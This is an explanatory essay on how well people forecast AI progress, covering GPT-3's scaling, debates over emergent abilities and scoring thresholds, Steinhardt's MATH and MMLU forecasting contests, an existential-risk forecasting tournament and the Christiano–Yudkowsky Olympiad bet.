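Unlike AlphaFold 2, which owed its lead to a new design, GPT-3, which the AI company OpenAI had announced six months earlier, in May 2020, was a much larger version of an existing design. It is a *language model*, a neural network that reads text and gives a probability to each possible next *token* (a word or part of a word). Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers inside it, to reduce its *loss*. Measured in bits, the loss is the average of −log₂(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The same formula measures a forecaster's surprise. *Perplexity* expresses the loss on another scale. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

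GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. Its predecessor, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion in 2019, and the largest comparable model before GPT-3 had 17 billion. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, describes a model with almost the same architecture as GPT-2. OpenAI also trained seven smaller versions, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, on the same mixture of text to see what size alone changed.

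### Learning a task from a few examples

Researchers had usually adapted a language model to a task by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on thousands of solved examples of that task. OpenAI instead tested GPT-3 mostly by *few-shot learning*, in which the prompt contains some solved examples, typically between 10 and 100, followed by a new problem. The model's parameters stayed fixed, so it could adapt to the task only through the prompt.

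The results were uneven. The table compares some of them with the best earlier scores, most of which came from fine-tuned systems (the one on LAMBADA did not).

| Test | GPT-3, few-shot | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA: supply the last word of a passage | 86.4% | 68.0% |
| TriviaQA: answer trivia questions | 71.2% | 68.0% |
| StoryCloze: choose the right ending for a story | 87.7% | 91.8% |
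| HellaSwag: choose the likeliest continuation | 79.3% | 85.6% |
| Natural Questions: answer factual questions | 29.9% | 44.5% |

GPT-3 also scored 65.2% on analogy questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam, where the average applicant scored 57%. When Brown and colleagues asked people to tell its short news articles from human ones, the readers were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. But GPT-3 scored 49.4%, no better than guessing, on Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

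GPT-3's arithmetic results became the best-known example of a sudden ability. The experimenters wrote ten kinds of problem, with 2,000 problems of each kind, and counted an answer as correct only if all of it was right. GPT-3 got 100% on two-digit addition, 80.2% on three-digit addition, about 25% on four-digit addition and under 10% on five-digit addition. The 13-billion-parameter version solved two-digit problems about half the time and everything else less than 10% of the time. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters solved three-digit addition problems less than 1% of the time.

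A model might answer arithmetic problems correctly because it memorized them from its training text. Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's training text for their three-digit problems and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. They also found that GPT-3 often failed to carry a one, a mistake that suggests calculation rather than recall.

### The loss stayed on its curve

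Earlier in 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had found that a language model's loss falls as a power law in the computing power used in training, so every tenfold increase in computing power cuts the loss by about the same percentage. Brown and colleagues found that this trend continued, with only small deviations, over another hundredfold increase in computing power.

Someone who trusted the curve and knew OpenAI's budget could therefore have predicted GPT-3's loss closely, but outsiders did not know the budget. The record number of parameters had grown about elevenfold in a year, from 1.5 billion in February 2019 to 17 billion in February 2020, when Microsoft released Turing-NLG. At that rate, the record in late May 2020 would have been about 35 billion. GPT-3 had 175 billion, which put it about eight months ahead of the trend.

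The jump is slightly larger when measured by perplexity. On the Penn Treebank, an old collection of text that researchers use to compare language models, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 35.8 and GPT-3 had 20.5. A participant in the 2021 debate between Christiano and Yudkowsky charted the earlier records on this test and judged GPT-3 to be one or two years ahead of ordinary progress. By either measure, the jump falls far short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, and it came from a sudden increase in inputs.

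The pseudonymous writer Gwern estimated in the essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that training GPT-3 cost only about $5 million and used only about twice the computing power of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program. OpenAI was ahead largely because it was willing to spend that much on a single language model, and other companies could have done the same.

### Did anyone expect it?

Just before GPT-3, a group of researchers noted that doubling the size of the best model had raised the score on the LAMBADA benchmark by only 1.5 points, and argued that adding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was the wrong path. GPT-3 then beat the record by 8 points without examples in the prompt and by 18 with them. Gwern said the continued gains surprised him, because he had thought that the performance curves were starting to flatten and that going beyond 100 billion parameters might be hard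 to justify.

GPT-3 surprised these people because a trend continued, just as a steady trend would have surprised the panel in the invented translation test, which gave it one chance in sixteen. OpenAI had made the better forecast and had spent its own money on it.

Other observers were disappointed. The blogger nostalgebraist (2020), who had worked a lot with GPT-2, wrote in the days after the announcement that GPT-3 was just a bigger GPT-2 and that the paper was the least interesting one imaginable about this kind of network. He was particularly unimpressed by the few-shot results. One of the paper's charts plotted performance against the number of examples in the prompt, and the line was nearly flat after the first example, so the model didn't seem to be learning much from the later ones. He also doubted that arithmetic was a good test of learning from examples, because someone who can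 add doesn't need fifty solved sums to understand the task.

He also argued in the comments that few-shot scores on Word in Context and many other tasks had mostly stopped rising by 175 billion parameters, still well below those of fine-tuned models, while the loss kept improving smoothly. He expected people to keep preferring fine-tuning in practice. GPT-3's loss didn't surprise him, and he thought its skills were too patchy to show that larger models would keep acquiring them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who writes about AI forecasting, replied that the GPT-2 paper had in effect predicted that larger models would gain more general abilities, and that OpenAI had now confirmed it.

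In the 2021 debate, Christiano generally held that AI progress mostly follows trends that can be extrapolated, while Yudkowsky thought the changes that matter often break from them. Christiano said GPT-3 was much closer to what he had expected than to what Yudkowsky's view implied. Yudkowsky replied that people earn credit only for predictions they state beforehand, and he gave some to Dario Amodei, one of the leaders of the GPT-3 project, who he said had clearly done this. Christiano agreed that without recorded predictions it was hard to tell who had been surprised. He had worked at OpenAI while it was developing these models, so his lack of surprise is weak evidence about what outsiders could have known.

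Gwern, the commenter who objected to drawing a trend line through the Go programs, argued that perplexity is the wrong thing to predict. The Penn Treebank curve doesn't show at which perplexity a model starts to write useful computer code or learn from a few examples. He asked whether anybody had said in 2018 that few-shot learning would appear at a given size. His opponent conceded that he knew of no one, but said this was a far more specific question than whether models would reach GPT-3's measured performance on time.

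In Go, a trend line was enough to forecast when machines would match the best human players, because those players' rating could be marked on the same chart. No one had an equivalent mark for language models. Gwern's opponents replied that one could sometimes be found, since people's ratings of how sensible a Google chatbot's answers were rose almost linearly as its perplexity fell. They also pointed out that nobody on Christiano's side had forecast that GPT-3 would lack its new skills, so that side had not been wrong about them. That seems right, but it is a small claim. Christiano's side had made no forecast of the skills at all, so the surprise cannot be measured in bits.

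Kokotajlo made the related argument that a smooth trend in one measure, such as perplexity, does not rule out a jump in another. A jump in any strategically important ability, such as reasoning or writing code, would matter just as much. He added that GPT-3 was probably not a jump in any of these, because it continued the trend set by the earlier GPT models, including the trend in spending. Someone arguing against him tried to estimate the most progress that a sudden rise in spending could bring. A secret five-year American programme costing about a trillion dollars would have cost ten thousand times as much as the largest projects of the time. That equals slightly less than four years of progress at the rate AI computing power was then growing. This estimate limits how far computing power could jump, but not how useful the extra computing power would turn out to be.

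### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

Two 2022 papers generalized the argument about GPT-3. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, described large language models as paradoxical. Their loss improves so regularly with size that a company can predict the loss of a bigger model, which makes it safer to invest in one. But it is much harder to predict what the bigger model will be able to do on a particular task.

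They compared this with the weather, where the temperature on a given day is harder to predict than the average for the season. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, and any one task is a tiny part of it. Suppose one token in every 100,000 is the answer to a three-digit sum. A model that cannot add has roughly a thousand answers to choose from and loses about 10 bits on each such token, while a model that can add loses almost none. Learning to add then lowers the average loss by 10 ÷ 100,000, or 0.0001 bits per token. The fall in perplexity from GPT-2 to GPT-3 on the Penn Treebank was worth about 0.8 bits per word, thousands of times as much, so no one could see the model learn to add by looking at the loss curve.

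Ganguli and colleagues gave two examples besides GPT-3's addition. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects where guessing gets 25%, DeepMind's language model Gopher scored under 30% at every size below 6 billion parameters and 60% at 280 billion. After a hundredfold increase in size with very little improvement, a Google model solved 6% of a set of programming problems at 68 billion parameters and 13% at 138 billion. Ganguli and colleagues warned that harmful abilities might appear in the same way, and that developers may not know of an ability until someone gives the model the right prompt.

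Wei, Tay and colleagues compiled a longer list in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They call an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and conclude that nobody can predict such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. The table gives a few of their examples.

| Ability | Model | Parameters when it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, fine-tuned to write out the steps | LaMDA | 40 million |
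| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Word problems in mathematics, reasoning step by step | LaMDA | 68 billion |
| MMLU, average over 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite false answers | Gopher | 280 billion |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion |

Brown and colleagues suggested that GPT-3 failed the Word in Context test because of its architecture or the way they had trained it, and proposed a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Nostalgebraist listed the test among those where scores stayed flat as models grew. Google then trained PaLM, which had the same kind of architecture as GPT-3 and three times as many parameters, and it scored well above chance. Both interpretations of the 2020 data were reasonable, but they underestimated how much increasing model size would help.

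The sizes in the table depend on the model as well as the task. Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion parameters to reach the arithmetic accuracy that GPT-3 began to show at 13 billion. Wei and colleagues say that better training data can make an ability appear in a smaller model, and the first row shows how much difference a change of method can make. They also count an ability as present while accuracy is still low. GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters got only 8% of three-digit additions right, so someone who wanted to rely on its sums would have said the ability appeared at 175 billion.

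The catalogue is a list of famous surprises, so it does not show how many tasks improved without a jump. Brown and colleagues found fairly smooth improvement with size on most of their tasks, including trivia questions and unscrambling words. BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests contributed by many researchers, is a better source for this. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that BIG-Bench's creators gave each task one score for how steadily performance rises with model size and another for how sharply it jumps.

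### All-or-nothing marking

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues (not the Schaeffer who wrote the Go article) replied that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. If a test gives no credit for a partly correct answer, a model can improve steadily for a long time while its score stays near zero.

Suppose a correct answer is 10 tokens long and the model gets each token right independently with probability *p*. The whole answer is then right with probability *p*¹⁰. The table gives this probability for several values of *p*, and does the same for shorter and longer answers.

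| Accuracy per token | 3-token answer | 10-token answer | 100-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 34% | 3% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 0.97 | 91% | 74% | 5% |
| 0.99 | 97% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 99.7% | 99% | 90% |

As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the score on the 10-token answer goes from 0.1% to 3%, a change few people would notice on a chart. Raising *p* to 0.9 takes the score to 35%, and raising it to 0.97 takes the score to 74%. The model's accuracy per token climbs steadily throughout, but on a chart of the score the ability would seem to appear suddenly.

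Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and accepted part of it. When they measured the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks with sudden jumps, it was improving even in small models whose scores were no better than chance. But they thought the explanation was incomplete, because some of the jumps in their list are on tests such as MMLU and Word in Context, where the model chooses among a few options and doesn't have to get every token of a long answer right.

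Multiple-choice tests have a different kind of threshold, because a model gets the mark only if it assigns the right option a higher probability than every other option. If the strongest wrong option has 30%, the model gets no mark when the right option rises from 5% to 29%, but gets the full mark at 31%. Scores can rise sharply if the questions are alike, because models then cross the threshold on many of them at about the same size. TruthfulQA's questions may be alike in this way, since they were chosen to make GPT-3 answer wrongly. This explanation is less convincing for MMLU, whose questions are more varied, so models should cross the thresholds at different sizes and the average score should rise more smoothly.

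GPT-3's addition scores are a good test of how far the *p*¹⁰ argument goes. If the answer to a three-digit sum has three digits, each right or wrong independently, the 8% score at 13 billion parameters implies about 43% accuracy per digit, and the 80% score at 175 billion implies about 93%. The marking exaggerates the improvement, but accuracy per digit still more than doubles. OpenAI trained no GPT-3 model between those two sizes, so the results don't show whether the improvement came suddenly. The formula also fails for longer sums. At 93% per digit, GPT-3 should have got about 75% of four-digit sums and 70% of five-digit sums right, but it got about 25% and under 10%. It must be less accurate per digit on longer sums, perhaps because it has to carry more often.

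Some abilities may also arrive suddenly inside the model, however people mark the answers. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern suggests how this could happen with arithmetic. A small network can lower its loss by memorising particular sums, because a table of some thousands of sums takes up less room than a general method for adding. As the training text includes more different sums, the table grows until the general method takes up less room, and the network switches to it. This was speculation, but the 2025 survey gives some support to the idea of real jumps. It reports that smoother marking removes some jumps but not others. For example, when researchers train the same model several times from different random starting points, some runs may acquire an ability and others may not, with few in between, although the average over many runs rises gradually.

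### Why better marking doesn't remove the surprise

All-or-nothing scoring is often the right measure for people who use a model. An accountant has no use for a total with one wrong digit out of ten, and a program with one wrong line may not run. In such cases, a sudden rise in the score means a sudden rise in the model's usefulness, even if its accuracy per token was rising steadily.

Schaeffer's argument does help a forecaster who already knows which ability to watch. She can measure accuracy per token in small models, extend the curve, and work out when the whole answer will usually be right. But small errors in her per-token estimate become large errors in her forecast for the whole answer. If she expects an accuracy of 0.90 per token and may be wrong by 0.03 in either direction, the chance that a 10-token answer is entirely right ranges from 25% to 48%. For a 100-token answer, the chance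 is 2% at 0.96 per token and 37% at 0.99. Wei and colleagues noted the same limit in their loss measurements, which showed the models improving but did not let them predict the size at which the scores would rise.

The harder problem is knowing what to measure. A researcher in 2019 could have tracked small models' accuracy on each digit of a sum, but only after deciding that a text predictor might learn arithmetic. Wei and colleagues list dozens of BIG-Bench tasks on which the largest models of 2022 did no better than chance, and call them the prime candidates for future emergence. The list is useful to forecasters, but it includes only tasks that someone has already thought of.

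### Sudden jumps in ordinary work

Most of the evidence for sudden abilities comes from short tests with a single right answer. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) looked for such abilities in ordinary paid work in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. If AI progress is a "crashing wave", models quickly go from nearly always failing at a group of tasks to nearly always succeeding. If it is a "rising tide", they improve gradually on nearly everything at once.

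A team at MIT took descriptions of more than 6,000 work tasks from a US Department of Labor database and wrote about 12,000 specific examples of them. Five language models, drawn from a pool of 41, answered each example. People with experience of the job rated each answer from 1 to 9 by how a manager would receive it, where 7 or more meant the manager could use it without edits. They gave more than 60,000 ratings and said how long each task takes a person.

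Sixty percent of the answers scored 7 or more, and this share fell only slowly as tasks got longer. For a task ten times as long, the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) fell by 0.27, which takes a model from 60% to about 53%. In data from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems mostly on software tasks, the fall is 1.08, enough to take a model from 60% to about 34%. The steeper the fall, the more abruptly improving models go from usually failing a long task to usually succeeding at it.

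Mertens and colleagues considered three explanations for the difference. METR's data include tasks that take only seconds, but the fall was still 0.99 when the shortest were left out. People may misjudge how long a task takes, but their typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to account for the gap. The researchers favour the third explanation, that the tasks are of different kinds, because METR's mostly have one correct result and the work tasks often do not.

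This fits the *p*¹⁰ table. Mertens and colleagues show that the slope can be read as a measure of how many steps in a task depend on one another. Finding a subtle bug may take a long chain of steps in which any mistake ruins the result. In a memo or a lesson plan, one weak paragraph leaves the rest usable, so a longer task is only slightly harder to do acceptably. Mertens and colleagues' cut-off of 7 is also a threshold, but it produced no sudden jumps here. This suggests that thresholds produce sudden jumps mainly when combined with long chains of steps.

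Newer models outperformed older ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks. From the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from 60% to more than 70%, a gain of about 8 to 10 percentage points a year. At that pace, they would reach success rates of 88% to 97% on most of these tasks by 2030. Mertens and colleagues treat this as a fast scenario, because growth in computing power may slow. They also see the gradual improvement as good news for governments, which would have several years to adapt.

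Their results are good evidence that average performance on office work does not jump. They are weaker evidence about particular abilities because, as Ganguli and colleagues noted, an average over thousands of tasks will be smooth even if some of the tasks are not. The models also had to answer in 700 words or fewer, from a prompt that contained everything they needed, which leaves out the long projects where mistakes accumulate. The team kept only tasks where GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time. That filter would probably exclude an ability that no model has yet, just as a similar filter based on what GPT-2 could do in 2019 would have excluded three-digit addition.

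## Forecasts for MATH, MMLU and the Mathematical Olympiad

Hardly anyone published a probability before AlphaGo, AlphaFold 2 or GPT-3, so nobody can measure those surprises in bits. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, set up a contest that would record probabilities in advance. He commissioned the forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. Forecasters gave a probability distribution for the best score that any AI system would have on each of four benchmarks on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

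MATH, which Steinhardt's group had released that year, consists of competition problems for high-school students, with no answer options to choose from. The best score was 6.9%, and Steinhardt thought most people would get fewer than half the problems right. On MMLU, the multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, GPT-3 had scored 43.9% with examples in the prompt, and UnifiedQA, a model built for answering questions, had scored 48.9%. The other two benchmarks tested whether a system could recognise actions in short videos (Something Something v2) and whether an image classifier stayed accurate when an attacker made small changes to the pictures (adversarial CIFAR-10).

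| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU were above the forecasters' 90% intervals, far into the upper tail. If those intervals left 5% on each side, the forecasters gave each result less than a 5% chance, so each was a surprise of more than 4.3 bits. The video and image results were within the range they thought plausible, though progress on the image test was slower than they expected. *Has Progress on Math been Surprising* (Steinhardt, 2022), an invited workshop talk, discussed what people should and shouldn't conclude from the miss on MATH.

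Steinhardt had not foreseen the progress on MATH either. The forecasters had expected scores of 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. In 2021 he noted that this path was consistent with about 80% by 2028, which "still just seems wild to me". AI reached roughly the score forecast for 2025 three years early. Steinhardt thinks a typical researcher in the field would have guessed even lower than the forecasters, but this is only his impression, because no researcher had registered a forecast in advance. At least one person had told his group that the dataset was pointless because its problems were so far beyond what AI could do.

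### One day and one system

The 50.3% came from Minerva, which Google built by training its language model PaLM further on scientific papers and web pages with mathematical notation. Minerva wrote out its reasoning step by step. It also attempted each problem many times and gave the most common answer, which works because correct attempts agree while wrong ones tend to give different answers. Steinhardt (2022) reports in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* that this voting alone added almost 17 points.

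Google announced Minerva on 30 June 2022, the last day that counted for the first round. Steinhardt heard that the timing was a coincidence. The best score before Minerva was about 7%, so if Google had waited one more day, the forecasters would have seemed a little too optimistic about MATH, and nobody would have cited the contest as evidence that they underrate AI. Because one publication can raise the best score by 43 points, forecasting the score on a fixed date partly means forecasting when a company will publish.

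It is hard to say whether progress on MATH departed from its earlier trend, because the benchmark had only one earlier score. For the same reason, the jump can't be expressed in years of earlier progress. On MMLU, GPT-2 (released in February 2019) scores 32.4%, and UnifiedQA scored 48.9% in October 2020. A line through those scores rises about 10 points a year and reaches 66% in June 2022, less than two points below the actual result. A line from GPT-2 to GPT-3 is flatter and reaches about 59%, which puts the result one year early. These systems did not all take the test under the same conditions, and a trend based on two scores is unreliable. Still, both lines lead to a higher number than the forecasters' 57.1%, which Gopher had already passed in December 2021. The surprise on MMLU seems to have come mostly from forecasts that were too low.

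### Were the intervals too narrow for a technical reason?

Hypermind's interface limited which distributions forecasters could enter, and on some questions it capped the standard deviation, which limited how wide their forecasts could be. Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a good general record, complained about the cap in his notes on the MMLU question. He later estimated a 40% chance that his 90% interval would have included the MMLU result if he had been free to widen it. For MATH, he put the chance at only about 10% and called his prediction quite poor.

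Steinhardt had also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 to predict the best MATH score in 2026, using a tool that accepted any distribution. He chose the group for its good track record and its interest in AI. The best score reached 50.3% in June 2022, which was near the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026. The group had therefore given about a one-in-four chance to a score at least that high in 2026, and presumably a far lower chance to one in 2022.

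Low pay may have mattered more. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000, spread over four years and 60 to 70 people, or about $20 per person per question. But Samotsvety's well-paid forecasters were wrong too, so low pay can't be the whole explanation.

A reader of Steinhardt's results pointed out that researchers had tried few systems on MATH by 2021, and that scores on a new benchmark often rise sharply once people start working on it. On LAMBADA, which tests guessing a passage's last word, the best score went from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the benchmark's release. A forecaster who considered this history would have given a wide distribution for MATH, even without any idea of how Minerva would work. The reader admitted that he was saying this in hindsight.

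### The forecasts for 2023

In July 2022 Steinhardt spent an hour with his research group forecasting the scores for June 2023. He estimated the MATH score in several ways. Extending the rise from 6.9% to 50.3% in a straight line gave 85.1%. Scores on other benchmarks had tended to slow after a first leap, so he cut the rate of improvement to 60% of that, which gave 71%. Adding up plausible improvements to Minerva, such as more mathematical training data and a better way of choosing among its solutions, also gave 71%, provided that somebody tried them. He put a 12% chance on nobody making significant progress, but noted that he had underestimated progress before. He settled on a median of 73%, close to the 74% on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts.

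For MMLU, he noticed that much of the next year's progress could come from combining the strengths of existing models. DeepMind's language model Chinchilla had the best overall score, 67.5%, but Minerva did much better on the scientific subjects. A single model with the strengths of both would score about 74.2%. Further gains at three-quarters of the earlier pace would raise that to 85%, and he chose a median forecast of 82%.

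| Benchmark | Hypermind median, July 2022 | Steinhardt's median | Result, June 2023 | Result's place in his distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 64.1% | 73% | 69.6% | 41st percentile |
| MMLU | 72.5% | 82% | 86.4% | 66th percentile |

In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) compared these results with other people's forecasts. Metaculus users had done slightly better than he had. The MATH result fell within the range that Hypermind's forecasters gave, but the MMLU result was far outside their range for the second year running. They had time to correct their second MMLU forecast, which closed in mid-August, a month after Steinhardt had publicly called their median too low and explained why.

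A result near the middle of a forecaster's distribution may mean that progress has become predictable, or only that the forecaster has learned to spread the probability widely. A crude way to tell these apart is to compare Steinhardt's forecasts with a baseline that spreads the probability evenly between the best score as of July 2022 and 100%. The MATH result would have been at the baseline's 39th percentile and the MMLU result at its 58th, which is about as good as Steinhardt's 41st and 66th. The middle 80% of Steinhardt's MATH distribution ran from 55% to 90%, not much narrower than the baseline's 55% to 95%.

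This suggests that the improvement between the rounds was mostly a lesson about how wide to make the distribution. It also shows how little two percentiles prove, which Steinhardt acknowledges. (Even spreading isn't a safe rule in general. For June 2022 it would have put Minerva's 50.3% near the middle, but if Google had published a day later, the actual score of 7% would have been at the very bottom.)

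His reasoning is better evidence of foresight, because he had written it down and could check it. For MMLU, he expected gains to come mainly from larger general-purpose models, and GPT-4 set the record with no special training for the test. For MATH, OpenAI researchers set the record by training GPT-4 further on mathematics. Steinhardt roughly attributes 8 points of the gain to training the model on its own correct step-by-step solutions, 5 to its larger size, 4 to a better balance of size and training data, and 2 to more data overall. He subtracts 1 point because the researchers used less mathematical text than Google had. He had listed most of these sources, at about the right magnitude, but had forgotten that a larger model usually also gets more data and that a new system can be worse than its predecessor in some respect.

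Extending the trend in a straight line overshot the MATH result by more than 15 points, and the forecast worked because he had assumed a slowdown of about the right size. It also worked because of the contest's rules. The same OpenAI researchers had a better way of choosing among many solutions, but they had trained it on data that the rules excluded. It added about 10 points, which would have put the result near 80%, at about his 70th percentile. Some six weeks after the deadline, other researchers reported 84.3% by letting GPT-4 write and run code. People argued over whether this counted, since the human contests behind the dataset ban calculators.

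Steinhardt also changed his mind about experts. In 2022 he thought, based on hallway conversations, that they underestimated AI even more than professional forecasters did. But experts did fairly well when they gave formal probabilities with a little money at stake. People have since run similar exercises for later years, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews one on 2025.

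### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A larger test of experts against professional forecasters took place in the same months. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to predict threats to humanity such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI, and to try to persuade one another. Some were *superforecasters*, generalists with strong records on earlier questions, and others were experts in the subjects. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* evaluates the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by the middle of 2025.

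Four of those questions were about AI performance. They covered scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a test of understanding long texts), and the year in which an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table gives the probabilities that each group of participants assigned to the actual outcomes, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, along with the surprise in bits.

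| Outcome | Superforecasters | Bits | Experts in the subject | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 3.4 | 21.4% | 2.2 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 3.8 | 25% | 2.0 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 2.3 | 43.5% | 1.2 |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 5.4 | 8.6% | 3.5 |
| Average | 9.7% | 3.7 | 24.6% | 2.2 |

The superforecasters' surprises add up to 15 bits, or one chance in about 32,000, if the four outcomes are treated as independent. They clearly weren't independent, because one wave of better language models raised all four scores. Somebody who underestimated that wave would have been wrong on all four questions because of one mistake. The four outcomes together can't have been more likely than the least likely of them, so the combined surprise was between 5.4 and 15 bits. The experts did better on every question, although *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines*, an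 analysis of the tournament's results, calls the sample of AI experts small.

Steinhardt's 2023 review had already found that the superforecasters' numbers were low partly because their initial MATH forecasts, made around July 2022, did not account for Minerva's result. Minerva had scored 50.3%, but their 95th percentile for 2024 was only 55%, so they were in effect giving about a 5% chance to a further gain of five points or more in two years. They later raised their forecasts, but not by enough.

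OpenAI and some outsiders knew GPT-4's MMLU score before the public did, so the result did not surprise them. One person who took part in both the tournament and the Hypermind contest said afterwards that he had stayed out of the MMLU question because he had learned the score many months before it was public.

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts were both much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who did about as well as a participant at the 3rd percentile.

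But the individual participants failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change and extrapolating the trend. Taking the median of all their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat trend extrapolation.

That result is weaker evidence for trend lines than it first appears. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules are hard to beat on both. Its overview doesn't give the rules' scores on the four AI questions alone, which had little past data for a trend line. On MATH, a line through the two scores available in mid-2022 would have passed 100% before the end of 2023.

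However, the forecasters expected green technology to advance much faster than it did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Plants that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. In both cases the experts were too optimistic about their own field and further off than the superforecasters. That casts some doubt on the experts' better AI forecasts. If experts tend to expect fast progress in whatever they study, they will be right when progress is fast, whether or not they understand its causes.

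The institute had hoped to use the short-run results to decide whose long-run judgements to trust, by checking whether the people who predicted 2024 well also agreed about the risk of human extinction by 2100. It divided the participants into four groups by accuracy and found no consistent difference in their views of long-run risk, and the correlations were all close to zero. Part of the reason may be that the 38 questions covered bioweapons, energy and nuclear weapons as well as AI, so participants could score well overall without any insight into AI. More questions will have answers in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written about the dangers of very capable AI, will say by then that artificial general intelligence (AI as broadly able as people are) exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

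### The Olympiad gold and the bet

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest in which high-school students have two sessions of four and a half hours each to solve six problems. Each problem is worth seven points and requires a written proof, not just an answer. In their 2021 debate, Christiano and Yudkowsky found a clear disagreement on only a few near-term events, one of which was an AI winning a gold medal. Christiano (2022) set out the terms of their bet the following February in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*.

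Christiano put the probability that an AI would win gold at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025 below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. The AI had to be built before the contest and keep to its time limits. Christiano had first given less than 4% to the capability existing by the end of 2025, but he raised his estimate after looking at past problems and the scores that had earned medals. He gave 4% to the harder feat of solving the single hardest problem, which under his rules was usually the sixth.

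They staked "epistemic credit", meaning extra weight for the winner's judgement afterwards. If an AI won a gold medal, Yudkowsky would gain one bit, because he had given that outcome twice the probability Christiano had. If none did, Christiano would gain only log₂(0.92 ÷ 0.84), or about an eighth of a bit, because both men had expected that outcome. Christiano had at first converted these credits into weights, with Yudkowsky's judgement counting twice as much as his own after a gold medal, and his own counting 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky's without one. He later withdrew this rule because neither man had thought carefully about the question.

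He also wrote that the bet was a weak test of his general outlook, because little money had gone into proving theorems by computer and there was "~no trend to extrapolate". Even so, he said that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", in which AI improves abruptly, from 30% to perhaps 50%.

In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. According to the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, quoted in Willison (2025), *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, OpenAI's model had the same time limits as the students, had no internet or tools, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language.

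*Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, tracked the bet between Yudkowsky and Christiano from 2022. It would resolve to yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Traders disagreed about the deadline, because Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025, while the written terms required an AI built before the contest. Christiano replied on the market's page that only the written terms were precise enough to settle a bet. The July results met those terms, and the market resolved to yes on 9 December with Christiano's confirmation.

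Yudkowsky won his bit, but the result surprised him too. He had given it a 16% chance, so his surprise was 2.6 bits, compared with 3.6 for Christiano and 5.4 for the superforecasters. Others were less surprised. One reader of Christiano's post had estimated 30%, and soon after the Manifold market opened, a trader pushed its price down from 58% to 40%, which would make the surprise about one bit. As with computer Go, how surprising the result was depends on whose forecast is used.

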